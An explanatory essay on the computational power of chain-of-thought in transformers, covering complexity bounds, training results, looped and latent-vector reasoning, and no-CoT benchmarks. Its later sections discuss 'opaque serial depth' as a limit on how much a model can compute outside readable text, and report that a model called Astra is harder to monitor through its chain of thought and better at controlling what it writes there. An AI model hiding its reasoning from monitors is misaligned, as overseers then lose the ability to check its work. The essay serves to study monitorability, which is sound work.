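The same method lets a transformer simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a fixed set of internal states and a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The tape can be too long to copy at every step, so in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction each token records only a change: the new state, the symbol written and the direction the head moved.

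The transformer works out the head's position and the symbol in that cell when it needs them. Suppose the head writes X in cell 0 and moves right, writes Y in cell 1 and moves right, then writes Z in cell 2 and moves left. The transformer adds up the moves to place the head at cell 1. It then finds the most recent earlier step with the head at that cell and reads the symbol written then, Y. The transformer needs one token for each step of the machine.

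Together with a bound in the other direction, this gives

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2).$$

Here $\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))$ is the set of problems that a Turing machine solves in about $t(n)$ steps, $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ is the set that a transformer solves with about $t(n)$ written tokens, and the tilde means logarithmic factors are ignored. The square comes from attention, since every token can attend to all the tokens before it.

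| Tokens written | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic in $n$ | Nothing outside TC0 |
| Linear | Everything a Turing machine solves in linear time, including the five-cup problem, but nothing that needs much more than quadratic time |
| Polynomial | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Everything a Turing machine can compute |

The result in the first row may be surprising, because even a few extra passes multiply the available depth. Li and colleagues prove it by trying every possible chain at once. If the input has 1,024 tokens and the model writes ten tokens, each 0 or 1, there are only 1,024 possible chains. For each chain, a circuit can check all ten tokens simultaneously, testing whether the model would have written each one after those before it. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit returns its answer. With a vocabulary of 128,000, the number of candidates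 is about $n^{17}$ for an input of $n$ tokens, which is enormous but still polynomial. The argument fails for longer chains, because the number of candidates then grows faster than any polynomial. Merrill and Sabharwal likewise found no concrete reasoning problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help.

If TC0 and NC1 are different, a transformer that writes a number of steps linear in the input length can solve problems that it cannot solve in a single pass. A quadratic number is enough to decide whether a directed graph has a path from one point to another. A polynomial number is enough to solve every problem in P, although Merrill and Sabharwal note that running a large model that many times is probably impractical.

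#### What the scale assumes

The positive results from Merrill and Sabharwal use an idealized form of attention, in which each token draws equally on the highest-scoring tokens and ignores the others. Real models give every token some weight. The proofs also assume logarithmic precision and a slightly more flexible form of layer normalization than usual, and in the Turing machine proof, a token cannot attend to itself. The upper limits on time do not depend on these special features. Li and colleagues prove the TC0 limit for logarithmic chains with fixed-point numbers, and leave open whether it holds for floating-point numbers whose exponents also grow.

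The idealized attention is probably not essential. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a 2026 proof that transformers with ordinary attention and logarithmic precision can simulate any Turing machine if the chain of steps can be as long as needed.

### Small models with and without a chain

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on four tasks. Three of them probably need serial work: composing rearrangements of five objects, repeated squaring, and evaluating a circuit. The fourth, adding numbers and keeping the remainder, is easy to do in parallel. They varied the number of layers and the length of the problems. Each training run lasted a million updates, and each update used 64 newly generated examples.

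Some models learned to give only the answer, and others learned to write the intermediate results first. A third group, in the "hint" condition, learned to predict the same intermediate results at places along the input but never read them back. Models that write the intermediate results can read them back, but they also get more information about the task during training. The hint condition is a useful control because it provides that information without letting the models read the results back.

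On the five-object task, accuracy without a chain mostly stayed near 20 percent, the rate expected from guessing one of five numbers. Only the models that wrote the order after every rearrangement solved the task well. Chains also beat hints on repeated squaring and circuit evaluation, especially for models with few layers. With a chain, a single layer was enough to express the squaring task perfectly. Without chains, models needed a very large number of layers for the three serial tasks or did not solve them at all.

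A chain counted as correct only if every token was right. On the parallel task, by contrast, shallow models in the hint condition did well on inputs of moderate length, though chains still helped with longer ones.

The comparison with hints is good evidence that reading the results back matters. But the failures show only that these models needed their steps in practice. This is especially clear in the squaring task, where each example used a prime below 1,000. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this does not meet the conditions under which cryptographers consider repeated squaring hard. There are 168 such primes and fewer than 1,000 starting numbers, and every sequence of remainders eventually repeats, so a network could in principle store the sequences, count the squarings and look up the answer in one pass. The models without chains still did poorly on the task, at least partly because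 of their training rather than a limit on what transformers can compute.

### How long must a chain be?

A proof that $n$ steps are enough does not show that $n$ steps are needed. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2025 paper by Bavandpour, Huang, Rofin and Hahn that proves lower bounds on chain length for various natural problems. The bounds apply to transformers with hard attention, in which each token draws only on the highest-scoring tokens.

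Some lower bounds on chain length follow from the scale. If TC0 and NC1 are different, the chain for the five-cup problem must grow faster than any fixed multiple of $\log n$. At constant precision, a stronger bound holds for parity, and it doesn't depend on a conjecture. Johan Håstad proved in the 1980s that constant-depth circuits without majority gates need exponentially many gates to compute parity. If a transformer could compute parity with a very short chain, a circuit that tried every possible chain would be smaller than Håstad's theorem allows. The chain must therefore grow at least as fast as some fixed power of $n$, although the power is small for networks with many layers.

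A chain can still skip lines. If a model has enough layers for ten rounds of combining shuffles in pairs, it can take the last order it wrote, apply about a thousand shuffles and write only the result. For a list of 262,144 shuffles, it would write roughly 256 lines instead of one per shuffle. Proofs that a model needs to write usually show that the chain must have a certain length, not that it must contain any particular line.

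Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that slightly longer chains solve strictly more problems. For any suitable function $r(n)$ that is at least $n$, and any $\varepsilon$ above 0,

$$\mathsf{CoT}(r(n)) \subsetneq \mathsf{CoT}(r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}).$$

For example, transformers that write about $n^{1.01}$ tokens on an input of length $n$ can solve some problem that no transformer can solve by writing about $n$. When $n$ is 10,000, these are roughly 10,965 and 10,000 tokens. But the theorem ignores constant factors, so it does not imply that an extra 965 tokens would help at that length.

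The proof starts from a much larger gap, between $r$ and $r^9$ written steps. Transformers with $r$ steps can do no more than Turing machines with $r^3$ steps. By a theorem from 1965, Turing machines with $r^9$ steps can do more than those with $r^3$, and transformers with $r^9$ steps can simulate them. So transformers can solve more problems with $r^9$ written steps than with $r$.

Le and colleagues narrow the gap by padding. Suppose, for contradiction, that $r$ steps and $r^{1+\varepsilon}$ steps solve exactly the same problems. If a problem can be solved in $r^{1+2\varepsilon}$ steps, adding a row of stars to each input makes the same chain count as only $r^{1+\varepsilon}$ steps relative to the longer input, so by assumption $r$ steps are enough for the padded problem. A transformer given the original input can write the stars itself and then continue, using at most about $r^{1+\varepsilon}$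 steps in all. So $r^{1+\varepsilon}$ and $r^{1+2\varepsilon}$ steps also solve the same problems. Each repetition of the argument doubles the extra exponent. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, ten repetitions take the exponent past 9, which contradicts the larger gap.

The theorem relies on the same idealized attention, logarithmic precision and flexible normalization as the Turing machine simulation. It also assumes that position encodings can include numbers calculated from the input's length, and that $r(n)$ grows fairly smoothly. Le and colleagues leave open what happens when chains are shorter than the input, and whether lengthening a chain by only a logarithmic factor ever helps.

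The hierarchy theorem relies on no unproved conjecture, but it supports the argument for machine inference less than it seems to. Longer chains provide more total work as well as more serial work, and the theorem does not separate the two. Merrill and Sabharwal's time limit has a similar consequence for a single pass. A transformer with vectors of fixed length and logarithmic precision does only about $n^2$ basic operations in one pass, ignoring logarithmic factors. Some problems in P provably take longer than that, so no transformer of this kind can solve them without writing, but it can with enough written steps. Those problems may still be in TC0, in which case a much wider network could do the extra work in parallel. The hierarchy theorem is therefore better evidence that written steps are a computational resource, like time, than that the work has to be done in sequence.

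### When training finds a chain

In all these constructions, a person chooses the weights. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that their positive results do not directly imply that a transformer can learn to use its steps well. More recent work has begun to prove that training can find suitable weights, first from examples that include the steps and then from examples that include only the answer.

#### Learning from written examples

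In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied a one-layer transformer without position encodings. Each problem gives a starting value and a list of actions that change it, and the model writes the value after every action. In the harder version, the actions rearrange a small set of values. With five values, the task is equivalent to following one of five cups through a series of shuffles, and it is already complete for NC1. Huang and colleagues proved that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error, finds weights that solve the task when the model writes these intermediate values.

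The feed-forward network first learns to apply a single action. Attention then learns to find the current value and the next action, which can be matched by the variable name they share. During training, the model is given the correct earlier steps and only has to predict the next one. The proof also fixes most of the attention weights at zero, so it covers a much simpler process than the training of a real language model.

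The type of action affects how far the learned method extends. In a cyclic task, where the actions are rotations, exactly one action leads from any given value to any other. If attention picks out the wrong action, the answer is usually wrong, so training corrects the mistake. With rearrangements of five objects, 24 of the 120 actions send a given position to the same new position. Attention can pick out the wrong action and still produce the right answer, so training does less to make it precise. This imprecision does little harm in short problems, but it matters in long ones, which have many more actions to confuse.

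Huang and colleagues trained models on cyclic problems with five actions, and the models were almost perfect on problems with up to 160. On the rearrangement task, the same training worked only up to a small multiple of five actions. The researchers then had a model write solutions to problems twice as long and trained it on those solutions. After they repeated this for lengths 10, 20 and 40, the model was nearly perfect at length 160. During these tests, it wrote every step itself, without corrections. The researchers also proved that repeated doubling of this kind works in their simplified setting.

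#### Learning from the answer alone

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) examines when rewarding only the final answer, a common way to train reasoning models, is enough to produce useful steps. The model in the study receives a starting point and a jumbled list of links that form two separate chains of points. It has to name the end of the chain that contains the starting point. It can write any number of points, and it stops when it writes the end of either chain.

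If TC0 and NC1 are different, no transformer of fixed depth can solve this task in one pass at every length. A one-layer transformer can solve it by writing each point on the way to the end. It can also earn nearly the same reward by moving back and forth at random along the correct chain until it reaches the end. So even when a model needs written steps and reaches the right answer through them, the steps may be a random walk rather than an orderly derivation.

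Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that training teaches the model the direct route if enough of the examples start near the end of a chain, and that the model then also works from more distant starting points. If every example starts far from the end, training changes almost nothing, even when training time grows exponentially with the length of the chain. Early in training, the model often jumps between the two chains. When it starts far from the end, it almost always jumps at least once, and after that it is equally likely to finish at either end. Becoming slightly better at moving forward therefore barely changes its chance of a reward, so the reward gives almost no guidance. When the model starts near the end, the same small improvement changes that chance noticeably.

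They then tested this with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary language model with about three billion parameters. The model had to find the value of a variable from a system of arithmetic equations. The researchers rewarded it for a correct answer in the right format and did not grade the steps. All the test problems had a complexity of 15, where complexity measures how much reasoning a problem requires.

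| Complexity of training problems | Accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model trained only on problems easier than the test did far better than the one trained only on problems as hard as the test. The second model still answered about half the questions correctly, so Ran-Milo and colleagues overstate the result when they call it a complete failure to generalize. They ruled out some other explanations for the gap. Longer training would probably not have closed it, because the training loss had leveled off, and easy problems still helped when the researchers kept the number of difficulty levels the same. Training on very easy problems alone also failed.

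In a simpler version of the task, each variable depended on only one other. Another language model examined 100 correct solutions and judged that 98 traced the variables back to a known value and then calculated forward. This suggests that rewarding correct answers can favor orderly steps even when nobody checks the steps. It does not show that the reward created the method, because the proof assumes a model that is already somewhat more likely to step forward than backward, and Qwen had learned from a lot of text before this training began.

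## Is writing the only way for a model to compute in sequence?

Premise 2 covers only standard transformers, where a written token is the only route from the last layer back to the first. Engineers can build a network that runs its layers several times before it writes a token, or one that passes a vector straight from its last layer back to its first.

### Measuring how much a model can do silently

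Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation that a model can do without passing through readable text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat everything the model does, from question to answer, as one large circuit. Each gate works on ordinary numbers instead of bits, and either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one. They then mark the points that a person could read, which in a standard transformer are the tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path from one marked point to the next, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the model.

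Their worked example is a network with one input, two layers of four units and one output.

1. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a function to the result, which takes 2 operations.
2. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights at the same time (1), adds them in pairs (2) and applies a function (1), which makes 4.
3. The output multiplies four numbers (1) and adds them in pairs (2), which makes 3.

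The depth is therefore at most 9. Finding the shallowest circuit for a real model is probably intractable, so the published figures are upper bounds based on one particular circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated these bounds by hand for Gemma 3, a family of Google models.

| Model | Bound for a text of $T$ tokens | Bound at maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | $4370 + 8\log_2 T$ | 4,490 |
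| Gemma 3 4B | $6036 + 10\log_2 T$ | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | $8482 + 16\log_2 T$ | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | $11322 + 20\log_2 T$ | 11,662 |

Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 to 20 operations. The smallest model has 26 layers, and most of its 4,490 operations are rounds of addition inside those layers, so the figure does not mean that the model can take 4,490 steps of reasoning without writing them down.

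Other designs can have far greater depth. In the next table, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ the length of the vectors and $C$ the number of intermediate steps.

| Design | How opaque serial depth grows |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Recurrent network, which passes a vector from each token to the next | $(L + T)\log D$ |
| Latent reasoning, which feeds vectors back in place of tokens | $L \cdot C\,(\log T + \log D)$ |
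| Text diffusion, which drafts all the tokens at once and revises them | The depth of one revision, if people can read the drafts |
| Unreadable memory that lasts from one question to the next | No limit in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

These results depend on what counts as readable. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, proposes a variant with a more specific rule. A token counts as readable if the model first learned its meaning from human text or similar material, and nobody has since added new symbols or trained the model to use its tokens as a code for something else, such as its own vectors. Text that becomes garbled during ordinary training still counts as readable, which Redwood accepts because it wants developers to be able to calculate the depth before they train a model.

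Redwood also calculates the bound with more powerful gates, which can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. Several operations then merge into one, and the bound for Gemma 3 1B falls from 4,490 to 1,954. Because the absolute figures depend so much on the choice of gate, ratios between designs are more informative. Even ratios can mislead, since the count for one open model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, includes 12,200 operations that only rescale small groups of numbers, which Redwood regards as a flaw in its definition. Still, by Redwood's count no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. Redwood estimates that depth will double only every three to four years if current trends continue, whereas a thousand steps of latent reasoning would multiply it by a thousand at once.

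### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same layers more than once before it produces a token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from July 2026. It has 22 layers and runs them twice, so each token gets 44 layers of processing. Compared with a model that has 44 separate layers, this saves the memory for 22 layers of weights but almost no computation.

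A fixed number of loops does not remove the theoretical limits on a single pass, because 44 is as much a constant as 22. Those limits change only if the number of loops can grow with the problem. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) proved that a single layer can then combine any list of $n$ rearrangements in about $\log_2 n$ loops. Each loop combines neighboring rearrangements, so a list of 1,024 takes ten loops, and the model doesn't need to write any steps.

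They also proved that a looped transformer can reproduce any written chain of $m$ steps in $m$ loops if the original model always picks its most probable token. The looped model receives the question followed by $m$ blank tokens. In the first loop, it works out what the original model would have written first and stores the result in the first blank position. In the second loop, it uses that result to fill the second position, and so on. A counter keeps each loop from overwriting filled positions. The looped model needs only a few more layers than the original and somewhat longer vectors.

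In experiments, small looped models matched or nearly matched networks with as many separate layers. Saunshi and colleagues trained networks to add 32 three-digit numbers without writing any steps. One layer run once got almost none of the sums right, one layer run 12 times got 99.6 percent, and 12 separate layers got 100 percent. On chained arithmetic problems, looping a single layer eight times raised accuracy from 24.5 to 73.2 percent, the same score as an eight-layer network. These tasks are small, and addition is easy to do in parallel, so the experiments show only that loops can replace layers.

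### Feeding vectors back in place of words

Coconut, a method Meta researchers published in 2024, feeds the vector from the model's top layer directly back in as the next input. The model doesn't have to choose a word, so it keeps the information that a single token could not hold.

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) compares written chains with Coconut and looped transformers. Suppose a circuit has a million gates arranged in 1,000 levels. A written chain can evaluate it with about a million tokens, one per gate. Latent reasoning can evaluate a whole level at a time if its vectors are wide enough to hold all the results. The number of iterations then depends on the circuit's depth rather than its size, so latent reasoning can finish in about 1,000 iterations.

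This difference leads to a theorem that latent reasoning with about $\log n$ iterations can solve exactly the problems in TC1, while a chain of about $\log n$ tokens stays within TC0. TC1 circuits are like those in TC0, except that their depth grows as $\log n$. If the two classes differ, as most theorists believe, latent reasoning is strictly more powerful than a written chain at that length. The proof allows a different network for each input length.

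Xu and Sato also trained small models on four tasks that parallel methods can solve.

| Task | Looped transformer | Written chain |
|---|---|---|
| Combining 64 rearrangements | 100% with 6 loops | 100% with 32 steps |
| Deciding whether two points are connected | 99.0% with 6 loops | 100% with 64 steps |
| Evaluating arithmetic expressions | 99.4% with 4 loops | 82.5% with 64 steps |
| Finding the cheapest way to turn one string into another | 90.7% with 8 loops | 94.8% with 64 steps |

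The looped models needed far fewer iterations, but each loop processes the whole text again and so takes more arithmetic than writing one token. Xu and Sato argue that the waiting time is similar, because current hardware is good at parallel work.

Written chains have an advantage on a different kind of problem, estimating certain quantities that are too hard to count exactly. A computer can estimate these by trying random cases. A model that picks its tokens partly at random can do this in its chain, whereas the latent methods in the comparison use no randomness until they produce an output. Xu and Sato proved that chains can make some estimates that latent reasoning cannot, if a standard conjecture about randomized algorithms is true. The advantage comes from the random choices rather than the words, so a latent method that could also make random choices would presumably match it.

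### How stored vectors can carry a chain

A transformer stores some of the vectors it computes for each token so that later tokens can attend to them. In a looped model, every loop produces its own set. Suppose a model runs ten loops per token and stores each set separately. The first loop on a new token then reads only what the first loop produced for earlier tokens. A result from the tenth loop can get back to the first only through the written token, so the model can run at most ten loops in sequence without relying on written tokens, however long the text becomes.

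Storing ten sets of vectors takes a lot of memory. A model can save memory by keeping only five and overwriting them, so that the sixth loop's vectors replace the first loop's. The first loop on the next token then reads a result that took six loops to produce. The model can develop that result through five more loops and store it for use on the following token. Over 1,000 tokens, an unwritten calculation could run through about 5,000 loops, even if the written words were filler and no single token received more than ten loops. The number of loops per token is therefore a poor guide to a model's total depth unless its developers also disclose what it stores and shares. Raschka reports that Nanbeige's developers tried sharing stored vectors between their model's two loops, but the model did worse, so they released the version that keeps them separate.

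*Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) describes a more direct way to compute in sequence. At each step, the network mixes the top-layer vector from the previous token with the word it has just written, and uses the mixture as its next input. The model still writes ordinary text, but the vectors passed from step to step form a second, unwritten chain of computation that can be as long as the text.

### Which models work this way

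The open looped models of 2025 and 2026 use few loops or are small. ByteDance's Ouro runs 48 layers four times. Huginn, a research model with 3.5 billion parameters, loops a block of four layers, and users can choose 64 loops or more. Raschka reports that Huginn's score on a test of everyday common sense levels off after about eight loops, while school mathematics and programming benefit from more. For Nanbeige, a third loop added little and slowed training. SMELT, a September 2026 study, estimated that looping half the layers twice reaches the same prediction error with 6.8 to 18 percent less training computation, which is useful but hardly makes the model fundamentally different. Even with 64 loops, Huginn applies only 260 layers per token, far fewer than an ordinary model can apply in sequence by writing 1,000 tokens.

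Other open models carry vectors forward without looping. Redwood Research rates the silent depth of Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma as high because the model passes vectors as well as draft text from one revision to the next. Kimi-K3, a large Chinese model, keeps a running internal state, but parallel computation can produce the same state in fairly few sequential steps, so Redwood counts only a moderate increase in silent depth.

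It is uncertain whether the most prominent case, OpenAI's Astra model, uses loops. At the start of September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model and would make it reveal less of its thinking. According to Raschka, the report described the technique as recurrent depth, which is another name for looping. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He neither confirmed nor denied that Astra uses loops. Raschka thinks it probably does, but notes that a model with twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4 would also fit Pachocki's statement.

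OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, and 99.9 percent on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3. Raschka puts its predecessor's ARC-AGI-3 score at 7.8 percent and attributes most of the improvement to better training and data. Astra also still writes a chain of thought, so its scores are weak evidence of what silent computation can achieve alone.

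Pachocki's assurance may not settle much either. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a post from that week, quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who objected that the number of loops could be an adjustable setting that OpenAI is keeping low for now. It also quotes Geoffrey Irving, who said experts on circuit complexity had told him that a limit on depth rules out little unless it is very low.

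### What is left for writing to do

Saunshi and colleagues' second theorem shows that a model that writes out its steps can be converted into a looped model that computes them silently. Suppose the original model solves the five-cup problem by writing down the order after each instruction. In the looped model, the blank positions come to hold the same orders in the same sequence, and each order still depends on the one before it. The only difference is that the first model prints its intermediate results, so if the first model infers its answer, it is hard to see why the second does not. Writing the steps down therefore cannot be what makes a process inference.

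A defender of machine inference can accept this, but Premise 5 then has to be about how intermediate results lead to a conclusion, wherever the model keeps them. The argument then also covers models that don't write out their steps. It may even cover an ordinary transformer that combines a short list of shuffles within its layers. But the defender can no longer identify inference by looking for text that the model needed.

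Writing still matters as evidence because other people can check a model's text for the intermediate results it has to write down. A model that can do more silently has to write down less. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that Astra is better at controlling what it writes there. OpenAI does not say why, but Raschka suggests that shorter chains may be enough to explain it. A model's vectors may also provide evidence, since Google DeepMind researchers report that they can often work out what DiffusionGemma's vectors encode. Redwood doubts that such methods can fully replace readable text, especially for larger models.

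Someone could object that this treats sentences as mere storage. A writer does not choose what a sentence means, so whether "the red cup is now second" is true depends on a standard outside the model. A person or a different model could also check that line, reject it or continue from it, whereas a vector from one network is usually meaningless to another. On this view, putting a step into public language makes it a claim that others can hold the writer to, and inferring means moving between such claims.

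Redwood's rule gives this objection some support, because under it a token's status depends on its roots in human language as well as its place in the circuit. But the rule also implies that producing sentences is not enough. Redwood imagines a system that translates its vectors into long passages of text after every pass and then translates them back. The passages might read well but could still serve only as a code for the vectors. If public language matters, the model has to use the sentences with their public meaning.

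The objection seems stronger as an account of arguing than of inferring. Giving someone an argument requires sentences they can assess, but a person can draw a conclusion and put it into words later, or never. The objection also depends on whether someone must actually read the sentences or only be able to. OpenAI has hidden most of its models' reasoning text from users since o1. If actual readers were necessary, the same computation could become an inference when someone opened the log. If the steps only need to be readable, the converted cup-shuffling model also qualifies, because its blank positions hold encoded tokens that a simple program could print.

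## Do trained models fail at hard arithmetic when they may not write?

Theorems about inputs of every length don't settle how well a trained model does on problems of ordinary size. Experimenters have tested this since 2021, mostly with arithmetic, by giving models the same problems with and without room to write steps. Models often fail when they can't write, but it is harder to find out why. Many failures that looked like a limit of the network have turned out to have other causes.

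### Early results

In 2021 Maxwell Nye and colleagues gave language models a "scratchpad", a space for writing intermediate results before the answer. One task was to evaluate polynomials, such as 2x² − 3x + 5 at x = 4. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) reports that the scratchpad raised accuracy from 8.8 to 20.1 percent. The scratchpad helped even more when the models added numbers longer than those in training.

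In the same year, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take two to eight steps. A typical problem might be to work out how much a baker takes in by selling 12 loaves in the morning and half as many in the afternoon, at 3 dollars each. A model with six billion parameters solved 20.6 percent of the problems after training on written solutions, and 5.2 percent after training to give only the answer.

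Kurtulush attributes this drop purely to the missing steps, but the two versions of the model also learned from different material, one from written solutions that show how a problem breaks down and the other from bare answers. Li and colleagues' "hint" condition controls for this kind of difference, but Cobbe's comparison does not. These results also come from weak models, since even the better version, which wrote out steps, got four in five problems wrong.

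### Three models on five tests

Kurtulush ran a larger comparison on three models from 2024. The tests were GSM8K; MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU and ARC-Challenge, multiple-choice tests of knowledge and school science; and HumanEval, a programming test. In the direct condition, the model had to answer at once in at most 32 tokens, or 64 on MATH and 256 on HumanEval. In the other condition, it could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning. Each model answered 800 questions per test, except on HumanEval, which has 164.

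| Test | Qwen 7B, direct / with steps | Llama 8B, direct / with steps | Qwen 32B, direct / with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1% / 91.1% | 13.8% / 73.6% | 39.9% / 93.8% |
| MATH | 16.8% / 84.3% | 4.7% / 63.3% | 31.9% / 87.3% |
| MMLU | 74.1% / 78.7% | 68.8% / 71.3% | 82.0% / 84.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.5% / 90.5% | 82.2% / 85.5% | 94.5% / 95.2% |

Written steps made a large difference in mathematics and almost none on the multiple-choice tests. A 2025 review by Zayne Sprague and colleagues, which Kurtulush cites, found a similar pattern across more than 100 papers. On MMLU, 95 percent of the benefit came from questions that had an equals sign in their text or in the model's response. In Kurtulush's programming tests, writing an explanation first raised the largest model's score by 23 points and lowered the smallest model's by 29. Kurtulush does not explain why.

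Memorized answers do not explain the gap in mathematics. Kurtulush repeated the GSM8K comparison with new names and numbers in the same kinds of problem. The largest model's score without written steps fell from 39.9 to 30.4 percent, so it may have memorized some of the original answers, but its gain from writing steps grew from 54 to 60 points.

Kurtulush's explanation is that a single pass has too little serial depth for these problems. The main evidence is that direct accuracy falls as problems need more calculations, while accuracy with steps barely changes. For the largest model on GSM8K, the results were:

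| Calculations in the solution | Problems | Direct | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2 to 3 | 444 | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4 to 6 | 294 | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 14 | 7.1% | 92.9% |

The sharp drop in accuracy after three calculations looks like a limit on depth. If the model were just making occasional silent mistakes that added up, accuracy should already have fallen between the first two rows, although 48 problems are too few to be sure.

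The first row is harder to explain this way, because a single calculation is not a long serial chain. The model failed almost half of the problems that needed only one calculation when it had to answer directly, but solved nearly all of them when it could write. Either the count omits steps the problems require, such as interpreting the question, or something other than depth causes the errors in direct answers.

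The theorems do not predict these failures either. Kurtulush labels GSM8K and MATH "P-complete", meaning among the hardest problems in P, but that term applies to problems that can grow without limit, and a GSM8K problem has at most eight steps. Constant-depth circuits can do each step, and eight such circuits in a row still have constant depth. Chen, Peng and Wu's unconditional bound does not apply to these tests either. Kurtulush calculates that it first applies to the smaller Qwen model at an input length of about $10^{10^{34}}$ tokens, and so treats it only as motivation.

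The 32-token limit is another weakness, because it allows 32 forward passes, not one. In theory this makes no difference, since Ran-Milo and colleagues note that their proof that a single pass cannot solve the chain-following task also covers any constant number of written steps. In practice, "12 + 6 = 18, 18 × 3 = 54" fits within the limit, so a model could have written some working. It could also have started on longer working and been cut off, and a scoring program might then have taken an intermediate number as its answer. Kurtulush points out that the models did well on multiple-choice questions under the same limit, but this shows only that 32 tokens are enough to write a letter.

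Kurtulush also acknowledges that the two conditions differ both in total computation and in whether the model can read back its results. The study is therefore good evidence that these models needed written steps in practice, but weaker evidence that serial depth was the reason.

### What newer models can solve at once

Researchers often describe the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. As *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* explains, a model's time horizon is the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. If a model solves half of the problems that take a person three minutes, its 50 percent time horizon is three minutes. Researchers estimate the horizon by fitting a curve such as

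$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^s},$$

where $p(t)$ is the model's success rate on tasks that take a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50 percent time horizon, and $s$ measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* applies this method to answers without written steps. It tests OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 37 sets of tasks, most of which require a very short answer. The table gives the accuracy of Astra and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, on some of these sets.

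| Test, without written steps | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Basic arithmetic | 100% | 100% |
| School word problems (GSM1k) | 84% | 97% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, a number puzzle on a grid | 3% | 15% |

GSM1k is a newer set of problems written to resemble GSM8K. Without written steps, Cobbe's 2021 model solved about one such problem in twenty, while Astra solves nearly all of them. So in practice, a strong model in late 2026 no longer needs written steps to solve school word problems. The 2021 result showed a need for written inference only in that generation of models.

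The time horizon is much less certain. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is 3 minutes. The estimate for Astra, based on the short-answer tasks alone, is 2.5 hours, but the fitted curve is almost flat, with $s$ at about 0.28. The curve implies that Astra solves 80 percent of one-minute tasks and about 35 percent of tasks that take a person 25 hours. The tests include too few long tasks to show where Astra starts to fail.

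To compensate, the researchers added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting from 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with a range from 8 minutes to an hour. They consider 15 to 40 minutes most likely. A commenter objected that Astra might well solve around half of real tasks lasting two to four hours, and that the data support only a figure somewhere above 8 minutes. The objection seems right, because the result depends heavily on how many imaginary sets the researchers add. If the added tasks start at two hours, one set gives an estimate of 1.1 hours and twenty sets give 16 minutes.

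METR, which introduced the time horizon, has a milder version of this problem with its ordinary measurements, in which models may write as much as they need. Its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that estimates depend more on the choice of analysis when models solve most of the available tasks. Correcting one modeling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent.

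Even an exact time horizon would not measure serial depth. A person may spend ten minutes on a problem because it contains many small calculations, most of which a network can do in parallel. Conversely, Subramani found in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without* that Astra often fails chained factual questions that a person who knew the facts could answer in under two minutes.

### Why multiplication is a poor test

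Long multiplication is the usual example of arithmetic that language models get wrong without steps. People learn it as a sequence of steps, but most of the work can be done in parallel. To multiply two four-digit numbers, a pupil multiplies each digit of one by each digit of the other. None of these 16 products depends on another. The pupil then adds up the products that belong in each column:

$$c_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j,$$

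where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right, and $c_k$ is the total for column $k$ before carrying.

A circuit can multiply every pair of digits, one from each number, at the same time. Majority gates can then add any number of these products, and handle the carries, in constant depth. Multiplication is therefore in TC0, however long the numbers are. The theorems for transformers with logarithmic precision give no reason to expect a single pass to fail at multiplication.

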